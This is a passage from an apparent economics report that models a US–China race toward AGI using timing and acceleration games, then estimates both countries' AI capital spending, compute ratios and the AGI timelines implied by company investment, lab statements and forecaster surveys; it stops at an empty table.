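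Because the patent's value fluctuates, a firm with no rival waits until the project is worth well over its cost. With a discount rate of 10%, volatility of 30% a year and no upward trend, Weeds's formulas put the threshold at 1.93 times the cost. If a rival is already at work with a hazard rate of 13.9%, the threshold falls to 1.54, and at a hazard rate of 4.6% it is 1.73. As the hazard rate grows very large, it falls to 1 and the value of waiting is gone. (An active rival also makes the project itself less valuable, so a firm may still start later than it would alone.)

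Those two hazard rates correspond to medians of 5 and 15 years. In Weeds's model both firms know the true rate, but if each side used its own estimate, the side that expects a later date would see less risk of losing the race during any given wait. That side is therefore more inclined to wait, both because it hopes for better evidence and because it fears pre-emption less.

Weeds finds that fear of a rival can also delay investment. Each firm knows that starting will provoke the other to start, so both may hold back for longer than a firm with no rival would. This outcome is more likely when the patent's value is volatile, the discount rate is high and the hazard rate is low. Two rivals who both thought AGI was distant might hold back in this way.

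*The Impact of Optimism on the Order and Timing of Entry* (Whalley and Zhang, 2019) models two entrepreneurs who are identical except that one expects the market to grow faster. The optimist enters first, but waits for a larger market than the first entrant would if neither were optimistic. The optimist can wait because the realist has less reason to go first, knowing that the optimist would soon follow and leave the realist little time alone in the market. Once the threat of the realist entering first is too weak to affect the optimist's timing, further optimism makes the optimist enter earlier.

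Market growth differs from the arrival date of AGI, but expecting faster growth or an earlier arrival raises the present value of investing. If the result for market growth carries over to AGI, moderate disagreement about AGI would delay the start of a race compared with a world in which both sides held the sceptic's view. Tan applies the logic of pre-emption directly to AGI and includes a catastrophe that would affect both sides.

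### The RAND model

In a RAND report, Abraham and colleagues model whether two countries will accelerate their work on AGI, and how its arrival date affects that choice. In the one-shot version, each country chooses either a baseline path or an accelerated path that gives less priority to reducing risk. A and B are again the payoffs for getting AGI first and second. If both countries choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

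Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so it pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. When c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Mutual acceleration is stable because a country whose rival is accelerating will suffer c anyway, and accelerating too improves its own chance of being first.

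The model over time adds rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case both countries collect an interim return from incremental progress and play again. The interim return is C for each country if both are on the baseline path and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. The game ends when AGI arrives. A country that keeps to one path can expect

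u + (p / (1 − p)) · v,

where u is its expected payoff on the arrival of AGI and v is its interim return per round. The factor p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. With one round a year, it is about 7 for a median of 5 years and about 21 for a median of 15, so the late believer counts three times as many years of interim returns.

Mutual restraint is now stable if

((1 − p) / p) · ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

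The right-hand side is what a country gives up each round by accelerating alone. If acceleration takes money and engineers away from profitable products, C is greater than F, and a distant date makes restraint easier because the sacrifice lasts longer. But if acceleration also produces better products in the meantime, F is greater than C, and a distant date makes restraint harder. A country could then accelerate for the interim returns even if it had little interest in AGI.

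The model has no discount rate between rounds. Adding one would not change the inequality, because it would shrink the value of both paths in the same proportion. The model also keeps p the same whatever the countries do, so acceleration affects who reaches AGI first and at what risk, but does not make AGI arrive sooner. This strong simplification removes one of the main reasons a country might accelerate, which is to collect the prize earlier.

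### When each country uses its own beliefs

In the RAND model, both countries share the same A, B, c, x and p. If they disagree about these values, each country has to compare payoffs using its own figures, so the single inequality becomes two. Like the bakers, each country predicts its rival's choice from the rival's figures.

In the one-shot game, a difference in beliefs between the two countries changes their behaviour surprisingly little. Suppose one country believes in a large first-mover advantage, while the other would hold back if its rival did. The first accelerates whatever its rival does, and the second accelerates because it expects the first to, so both countries race.

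Interim returns allow the two countries to behave differently. Take invented payoffs of A = 100, B = 20, c = 6 and x = 0.3, and let interim returns be 3 a year on the baseline path and 2 a year on the accelerated path, whatever the rival does. The countries disagree only about the date, with medians of 5 and 15 years. Accelerating costs either of them 1 a year in interim returns. Averaged over the years before AGI, the benefit of accelerating is:

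| Belief about the date | Benefit per year if the rival is on the baseline path | Benefit per year if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 5 years | 1.49 | 2.38 |
| Median of 15 years | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The country that expects the early date accelerates in either case, and the country that expects the late date holds back in both. With these payoffs, the two countries would make the same choice if they expected the same date, whatever that date was. They would both accelerate if they expected the early date and both hold back if they expected the late one.

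The disagreement also weakens a remedy that Abraham and colleagues consider. Countries can sometimes sustain restraint by threatening that if either one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. A credible threat would deter the early believer in the example, because it values mutual restraint at about 80 and mutual acceleration at about 67. But the threat is credible only if the other country would carry it out, which Abraham and colleagues assume. The late believer would rather stay on the baseline path and keep its interim returns, even if its rival accelerates. The early believer knows this and values accelerating alone at about 83, so it accelerates.

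## What the United States and China spend on AI

The models in the last two sections need race spending as an input, but nobody publishes a figure for it. The closest published figures are for capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Estimates of 2026 capex imply that American companies are spending between 4.7 and 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones, and the best single estimate is 5.8 times. American-to-Chinese ratios of computing power and data-centre capacity vary much more widely, from under 2 to 31.

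### Who is in the Chinese total

The central figure, a US-to-China spending ratio of 5.8, comes from *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) by the research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium surveyed 13 Chinese companies and expects their AI capital spending to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, up 103% from 2025. It puts data-centre investment in the United States at about $800 billion. Rhodium also estimates that China spends 15–20% of what the United States does, which is equivalent to a ratio of between 5 and 6.7.

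Of the 13 companies, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are hyperscalers, meaning they run very large cloud data centres. Huawei makes equipment and chips, and China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned carriers. Zhipu AI and MiniMax develop models, and GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei rent out data-centre space.

ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and probably the largest spender in China, is not on the list. But Rhodium says that ByteDance's enlarged plan contributes more than any other to this year's increase, so the 932 billion yuan seems to include it. Rough arithmetic supports this. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* gives an early target of 160 billion yuan. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that the company had raised its plan by at least 25% by May. If it raised the plan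 from 160 billion, the new one is at least 200 billion.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, about 132 billion in the second quarter alone. If they keep up the second-quarter pace, they will spend about 470 billion over the year. The other ten companies would then have to spend about 260 billion if Rhodium's total includes ByteDance, and 460 billion, almost as much as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together, if it doesn't. If Rhodium did leave ByteDance out, the Chinese total should be about $169 billion, and the ratio of American to Chinese spending would fall to 4.7.

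The Chinese total has other gaps. ByteDance rents nearly all of its data centres, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The listed landlords GDS and VNET have won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed since 2024. Several of the largest landlords are unlisted, so a survey of listed companies misses what they build. Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter. These appear in its operating cash flow and not in its capex, which Rhodium puts at 59 billion yuan.

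The American total has errors in both directions. Company-wide capex includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out many leases. The six largest American hyperscalers have about $1.2 trillion in data-centre lease commitments, according to Moody's figures in Caixin Global (2026). Some American capex also pays for computing power that Chinese companies use. If an American cloud company buys chips and rents them to ByteDance, for example, the purchase counts towards American capex. Everlyn and colleagues count hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent from Western clouds.

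### Narrower and wider counts

Goldman Sachs compares only the largest cloud companies. According to its figures, which Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* reports in Chinese, Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Oracle will spend over $750 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu will spend $100 billion, a ratio of 7.5. This is higher than Rhodium's ratio mostly because Goldman's Chinese total excludes Huawei and the state carriers.

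Goldman warns against reading this as a measure of computing capacity, because data centres cost much less to build in China and the state directs a large part of Chinese AI investment. The government's plan for 2026–2030 includes 2 trillion yuan for a national computing network, or about $60 billion a year if spread evenly. If none of it passed through Goldman's four companies, the Chinese total would be $160 billion and the ratio would be 4.7. Rhodium's total already includes the state carriers, which probably spend some of the same money, so adding the whole $60 billion to it would probably count some spending twice.

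Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion in 2026 and the six largest American hyperscalers to spend over $785 billion, about 4.8 to 5.6 times as much.

The gap is far wider for investment in private AI companies, which came to $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 (Stan, 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*). But this measure misses most of what China spends on developing models, because the parent companies of the leading Chinese developers fund them from their own cash flow, according to UBS Securities in Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. Adding private investment to capex would also count some spending twice, because labs spend much of the money they raise from investors on renting computing power, and the cloud companies' capex already includes the chips.

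### Growth since 2025

Rhodium's growth rate implies that the Chinese companies spent about 459 billion yuan in 2025. That was $65 billion at the late-2025 exchange rate, the same as Moody's figure for that year.

For the United States, the closest match is the $380 billion that Wachter and Wachter give for the five largest technology firms in 2025. Goldman gives $750 billion for five firms in 2026, so American spending has also roughly doubled. The ratio of these American figures to Rhodium's Chinese ones fell only slightly, from 5.8 in 2025 to 5.4 in 2026. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites a wider estimate, that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. By that estimate, the 2025 ratio would be 7.5 and American spending would have grown only 63%, to $800 billion, which would mean that China has been catching up.

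Some sources put the 2025 ratio of American to Chinese spending at ten. UBS Securities estimated that leading Chinese internet companies would spend about 400 billion yuan, a tenth of what their American peers would. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from a research institute at the Bank of Finland, cites a Rhodium estimate of the same size. If American spending was ten times $65 billion, or $650 billion, it would need to grow by only 23% to reach $800 billion. That is hard to believe given how fast the American hyperscalers have been growing, so the ratio of ten probably covers different groups of companies from the 2026 figures.

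The investment bank Jefferies measures growth the same way in both countries, and 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) reports its figures. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, capex grew by 30% at the Chinese cloud companies and by 76% at their American peers. In the second quarter alone, it grew by 105% at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu and by 88% at the three big American clouds. On this evidence, China has been catching up for only one quarter, and much of the doubling that Rhodium expects for 2026 depends on the second half of the year.

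Relative to revenue, the difference in capex between American and Chinese cloud companies is now fairly small. In the second quarter of 2026, the Chinese companies spent 25% of their revenue on capex and the American ones spent 33%. UBS put the shares for the third quarter of 2025 at 10% and 27%.

### Money and computing power

In a Tullock contest, unit costs affect who wins but not the ratio of the two sides' spending. We therefore need spending figures to infer the prizes, and computing power to judge who is likely to win. The two measures can differ widely if one side pays more for its chips.

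AI chips vary in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure peak performance relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5. This measure understates the usefulness of some chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with low peak performance but a lot of memory bandwidth, which suits it to running trained models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

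ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every route by which Chinese companies get chips:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

The total for Chinese companies is about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, is nearly the same. The world total is about 20 million. If American companies can use everything that Chinese companies can't, the ratio of the American total to the Chinese total is about 6, and ChinaTalk's range gives ratios from 3 to 10. Chips rented abroad are the largest and least certain part of the Chinese total. Counting only chips inside China raises the ratio to about 10.

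*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counts each supercomputer in the country where it is located. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1.

These are accumulated stocks, and they include chips that China bought before American export controls tightened. New supply is much more unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. IFP, a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no American chip exports to China and no smuggling. The ratio would fall below 4 if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a powerful Nvidia chip. The true ratio for 2026 probably lies between these, since Chinese companies rent and smuggle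 chips and Rhodium reports that their access to Nvidia's H200 is getting easier.

### What one Chinese site costs

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, lets us compare money and computing power at a single site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings. They estimated how much power the computers inside could draw from how much heat the units could remove. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably installed, allowing four months between sale and installation.

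Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as many. This comparison is weak evidence about national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many sites. Horinger is probably among China's largest sites, though, and Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

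Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. If Chinese companies spent all of Rhodium's $139 billion on sites like this one, they would get about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is twice ChinaTalk's count of all Chinese-made chips sold to date. Some of the $139 billion is therefore probably going to imported chips, to buildings that will get their chips later, or to equipment that has little to do with AI.

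### Counting every data centre

China looks much closer to the United States when the count covers all data centres, including those that run ordinary websites and company software. The International Energy Agency put American capacity at 52 gigawatts and Chinese capacity at 28 at the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global, an American-to-Chinese ratio of 1.9. Goldman put Chinese capacity at 60% of American capacity in mid-2025, a ratio of 1.7. Everlyn and colleagues put the United States at 56 gigawatts and China at just over 24 at the end of 2026, a ratio of 2.3. They note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

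On planned growth the two countries are closer still. The agency expects the United States to add 48 gigawatts by 2030 and China 39.

These totals are a poor measure of AI computing. Cottier and Bye left out part of the Horinger campus because it has so few cooling towers that they think it unlikely to house powerful AI chips, but a count of all data centres would include it. Chinese data centres also have high vacancy rates, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity than Nvidia's.

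### Exchange rates and local prices

All the dollar figures for China use market exchange rates. Economists comparing living standards often use a rate that adjusts for local prices, which would make Chinese spending look larger because many things are cheaper in China. For data centres, that adjustment is right for land and construction but wrong for chips.

Suppose, with invented shares, that 30% of Chinese capex is spent on land and construction, which cost half as much as in the United States. The $139 billion then buys what would cost $181 billion in the United States, and the ratio falls from 5.8 to 4.4. Suppose also that the other 70%, spent on chips and equipment, buys half as much computing power per dollar as it would in the United States. The $139 billion then buys what would cost $132 billion in the United States, and the ratio rises to 6.1. The two corrections nearly cancel,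 though with other shares they would not.

Exchange rates also affect measured growth. Chinese capex rises by 103% in yuan but by about 114% in dollars, because the yuan rose against the dollar between the two years.

### How much of it is race spending

None of these sources separates race spending from other spending, and revenue figures give only a hint of the split. China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, according to Rhodium figures that Stan reports. That is under 8% of this year's Chinese capex. OpenAI and Anthropic together report about ten times as much revenue, or roughly 13% of American capex.

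The remaining 87% or 92% should not be counted as race spending, because a data centre has several years to earn back its cost and many of its returns never appear as AI revenue. Jefferies argues that Tencent and Alibaba can recover their investment through better-targeted advertising, better shopping recommendations and cheaper internal research, whereas the American clouds depend more on selling computing power. If that is right, race spending is a smaller share of China's total than of America's, and the gap in race spending is wider than the gap in capex.

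To see how much this matters, we can treat race spending as the part of capex that ordinary income will never cover. If both countries recover the same share of their capex, the ratio of American to Chinese race spending stays at 5.8. If American companies recover half and Chinese companies three quarters, race spending is $400 billion against about $35 billion, a ratio of 11.5. If those shares are reversed, race spending is $200 billion against about $70 billion, a ratio of 2.9. These shares are invented, but no source rules out either pair.

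Even when companies spend on AI to beat a rival, that rival may be in their own country. Google builds data centres partly to keep up with Microsoft, and ByteDance competes with Alibaba for cloud customers. A model with one American player and one Chinese player treats all of this spending as part of a contest between the two countries.

The models will use the first row of the table below. The second row keeps the central capex figures and changes only the invented recovery shares.

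| Ratio of the United States to China | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capex, 2026 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Race spending, 2026 (illustration) | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | – | 23 | – |
| Accumulated AI computing power | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| New AI computing power, 2026 (forecasts) | under 4 | – | 31 |
| Capacity of all data centres, 2025–26 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

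## What American companies and investors expect from AI

American companies spend about $800 billion a year on AI. This spending is better evidence of how large they expect the gains to be than of when they expect AGI to arrive. For dates, we have to rely on statements by company leaders, employees and outside forecasters, whose estimates range from 2027 to 2050.

### Inferring beliefs from investment

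Suppose Rosa has always had ten ovens and now orders seventeen more. If she buys ovens only until the last one just pays for itself, and neither the price of ovens nor the cost of borrowing has changed, an outsider can infer that she expects about 2.7 times as much business.

Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five firms' capex was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecasts are $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. Most of the 2026 figure comes from the companies' own guidance. No company has given guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimate that year's figure from leases, orders and capacity plans.

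They write the AI sector's yearly output as

Y = z^(1−α) · K^α,

where K is the sector's capital, z is its productivity, and α is capital's share of income, which they set at one third. One more dollar of capital adds α·(z/K)^(1−α) to yearly output. Firms should keep investing until that falls to r + δ, the return that investors require plus the rate at which capital loses its value. If r and δ stay the same, firms always stop at the same ratio of z to K. So if productivity rises 2.7-fold, they want 2.7 times as much capital.

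To find the rise in productivity, Wachter and Wachter first estimate the capital the firms had before the boom. They assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value a year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. These assumptions imply starting capital of $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion.

Between 2024 and 2027 the five firms will have spent $2,452 billion. In the model, they expand their capital by a factor f in the first year and then maintain it for three more. Their spending is

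620 · (0.25 + (f − 1) + 3 · 0.25 · f) = 2,452,

where the first term replaces the equipment that wears out in the first year, the second pays for the expansion, and the third replaces what wears out afterwards. The solution is f = 2.69. If the marginal investment just breaks even, the firms must believe that AI productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7.

A rise of that size would make American GDP about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be, adding 0.8 percentage points to growth each year. The AI sector would grow from about 3% of the economy to 8%. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% in ten years.

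### The profit the capital must earn

The same numbers show how much the firms have to earn. At the end of the expansion they own 2.69 × $620 billion, or $1.67 trillion of AI capital. Each year it loses 25% of its value, and Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return. The capital must therefore earn

(0.15 + 0.25) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $670 billion a year

after running costs but before depreciation. The capital that the firms had in 2022 already had to earn about $250 billion, so yearly profits must rise by about $420 billion.

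The total is about 2% of American GDP and six times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair to the cloud companies, because it leaves out what they earn from AI through advertising, shopping and their other customers. But it also counts the two labs' revenue before costs.

If investors required a 10% return instead of 15%, the capital would have to earn $580 billion a year, and if they required 25%, $830 billion. Slower depreciation makes little difference. If capital depreciated at 15% a year, each dollar of it would have to earn less, but the firms would have started with more capital and would end up with $2.3 trillion, which would have to earn about $690 billion a year.

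### Later booms

The factor of 2.7 describes a boom that managers think has already happened. Wachter and Wachter then add the possibility of further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
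| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it expresses the greatest uncertainty about whether a boom will come, not because investment implied it. They chose the years because industry forecasts cluster there. The model also assumes that before 2028 firms don't see the further booms coming, which Wachter and Wachter admit is unrealistic. If firms were already building for those booms, the boom that has happened so far would be smaller than 2.7.

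For the years after 2030, the yearly probability of an AI boom comes from share prices in May 2026, before that autumn's fall in AI shares. The dividend yield on large American companies was about 1%, and investors required a real return of about 8%, so dividends had to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives the AI sector that growth rate on average. The estimate is rough because it assumes the whole stock market grows like the AI sector.

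### Where the inference is weak

The biggest problem for our purposes is that investment cannot separate the size of a boom from its probability. In the model, if firms give a probability p to productivity rising by a factor f next year, the capital they want rises by a factor of

((1 − p) + p · f^(2/3))^(3/2).

By this formula, an even chance of a 4.9-fold rise, or a one in ten chance of a 33-fold rise, justifies as much capital as a 2.7-fold rise that has already happened. These two cases are illustrations calculated here from the model. A company that sees AI as a very good business tool could therefore build the same data centres as one that sees it as a long shot at AGI.

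Racing creates a second problem. Wachter and Wachter note that when the winner takes most of the market, each firm may invest as if it will win, and together they invest more than any single consistent set of beliefs would justify. Their method attributes every dollar to productivity. If a quarter of the $2,452 billion were race spending, a share chosen only for illustration, the rest would imply a factor of only 2.1.

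The AI build-out may be a bubble, in which case the firms are wrong about productivity and the growth will not come. That would make the growth forecast wrong but would matter less for a race model, because rivals act on their beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

The remaining measurement problems could bias the estimate in either direction. The factor falls to 2.2 with slower depreciation, and would be 2.4 if the firms spent no more in 2027 than in 2026. But some of the 2022 capex paid for warehouses and offices, so AI capital was smaller that year, and has grown faster since, than the estimate assumes. The five-firm sample also excludes xAI and specialist data-centre companies such as CoreWeave, which together spent about $41 billion in 2025. Firms that want to protect a monopoly may also invest less than their beliefs would justify.

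### What the laboratories say

Leaders of AI laboratories expect extremely capable AI within a few years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In 2024 he thought this could come as early as 2026. In February 2026 he expected it around 2028, and expected the industry to be spending trillions of dollars a year on infrastructure by 2028 or 2029. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that the economy would probably double in five or six years.

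Wachter and Wachter value what Amodei describes as the output of 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. That comes to about $52 trillion a year, more than today's American GDP. In their model, reaching this would take about one more boom than the most extreme scenario allows, so even the spending planned through 2027 is modest compared with what Amodei says he expects.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI said that it aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and the researcher could set its own research questions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had met the first goal on time and was making strong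 progress towards the second. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday.

A target is weaker evidence of what a company believes than a forecast is, since the company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. But OpenAI announced these dates along with plans for $1.4 trillion of computing power, which it would struggle to pay for if AI stopped improving.

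Lab employees have less reason to exaggerate in an internal poll. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the employees and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could take over at least 80% of their current work by then.

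PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, explains that these questions concern what AI will be technically able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The two polls differed slightly in the answers they allowed. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. The staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know".

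The researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to see what growth they implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed more to the gap than any other beliefs in the survey. The two groups reasoned alike about unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs. The researchers conclude that the groups have different experience of what AI can do. If so, part of the American disagreement about AI resembles a difference in private information and could shrink as the public gets to use the same systems.

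### What outside forecasters say

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups thought there was about an 80% chance of this happening this century. Assuming it does, the median expert gave 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster gave 2047.

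At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

These forecasts are 23 years apart partly because their definitions differ. AI could take over AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect, so the first milestone could come well before the second.

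| Whose expectation | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers preferable to the best humans | 2027 |
| OpenAI (target) | AI that sets its own research questions | March 2028 |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses" | about 2028 |
| Anthropic staff | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| American adults | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 39% say by 2030 |
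| Superforecasters | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if this century |
| Experts | AI better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2050, if this century |

The institute's panel was much closer to the laboratories on the narrower question of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028.

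Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly, as events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The institute also acknowledges, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. These are good reasons to give the 2050 median less weight, though 18 months is a limited test of forecasts about decades.

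### Whose belief counts

A model with one American player needs a single set of beliefs for that player, even though a laboratory's founder may expect AGI in 2028 while the cloud company that builds its data centres, the bank that lends the money and the government that grants the permits all expect something else.

When inferring beliefs about AI from an investment, it is useful to ask who loses money if the optimists are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company can build a $10 billion data centre for a laboratory. If the laboratory does well, it will pay $12 billion in rent. If it fails, the cloud company can rent the building to someone else for $6 billion. The cloud company expects to break even only if it thinks the laboratory has at least a two in three chance of doing well. But if the laboratory pays $4 billion of the rent in advance, the cloud company gets at least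 $10 billion in either case, and will build even if it thinks AGI will never arrive. The decision to build then depends on what the laboratory and its investors believe.

Oracle, for example, told investors that for most of the equipment in its large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance or supply the chips themselves. When Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation for each firm separately, the implied rise in productivity is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle started from only $5 billion of capex in 2022, and its reported capex reflects its customers' expectations as well as its own, so its higher figure doesn't show that its managers are the most optimistic.

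Lenders need to believe much less about AI. However valuable AGI turns out to be, a lender gets back only its money with interest, so it mainly cares whether the borrower could still repay if AI disappoints. Meta raised about $30 billion from bonds in late 2025, which it could repay from advertising revenue. Alphabet has promised over $70 billion of financial support for data centres and energy projects that other companies are building, so those companies' lenders can rely on Alphabet's credit instead of forecasts about AI.

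Winning might bring the government military and diplomatic advantages that no company could sell, so its prize could be larger than the companies' combined. But the capex figures come from companies and contain almost no evidence about the government's prize. They are best read as a mixture of the beliefs of laboratories and cloud companies. Lenders limit how much either can act on those beliefs.

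### Whether ordinary demand explains the build-out

Cloud companies may not need to believe in AGI to build more capacity, because they already have more orders than they can fill. In early 2026, Microsoft had $627 billion in contracted business it had not yet delivered, Oracle $553 billion, and Google's cloud division $460 billion, according to company filings that Wachter and Wachter collect. The total of $1.64 trillion is about 1.6 times what the three companies will spend on capex in 2026 and 2027 combined. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

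The inference from investment is consistent with this account, because a 2.7-fold rise in productivity that has already happened would create plenty of ordinary demand without AGI.

But the orders will bring in revenue only if the customers can pay, and some of the largest customers are the laboratories. OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity from 2027, and Anthropic has agreed to secure up to 5. If the laboratories can pay only if AI keeps improving quickly, then a cloud company that builds for them is indirectly betting on rapid progress. The backlogs also cover many years, include ordinary software, and measure revenue, whereas the capital has to earn $670 billion a year in profit.

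Ordinary demand and expectations of AGI probably each explain part of the spending. We could separate the two by watching how orders respond to news. If a major laboratory announced that progress had stalled, orders based on AGI would shrink, while those based on ordinary demand would continue. Until something like that happens, we can only assume what share of capex ordinary customers will repay, and therefore how much is race spending.

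### A range for the American prize

To put a value on the American prize, we need to know how much America would gain from AI and how much of that gain depends on beating China.

*How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports three scenarios that Anthropic has published for American GDP in January 2030. Without AI, GDP would be $33.6 trillion a year. With AI it would be $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion, a gain of about $0.5 trillion, $2.8 trillion or $10.9 trillion a year. We can use these gains to approximate the yearly gain once AGI arrives. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave investors a higher figure of $26.5 trillion a year for its potential AI market, but $22.7 trillion of that is an estimate of the world's entire digital economy.

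Most of the gain would reach the United States even if China were first, because the second country can adopt the technology too. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of each year's gain depends on winning and that the advantage lasts five years. The value of winning on the day AGI arrives, V, is then half of one year's gain. The 10% and the five years are invented, and V is proportional to each.

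The high case uses a median date of 2028, in line with the laboratories, and the low case uses the expert panel's 2050. The middle case uses 2031 because most American adults expect a Nobel-level discovery after 2030, but over a third expect it sooner. The 80% chance in the low case also comes from the panel, and the chances in the other two cases are assumptions. The last row of the table uses a discount rate of 10% a year from the end of 2026 and a constant hazard rate.

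| American inputs | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
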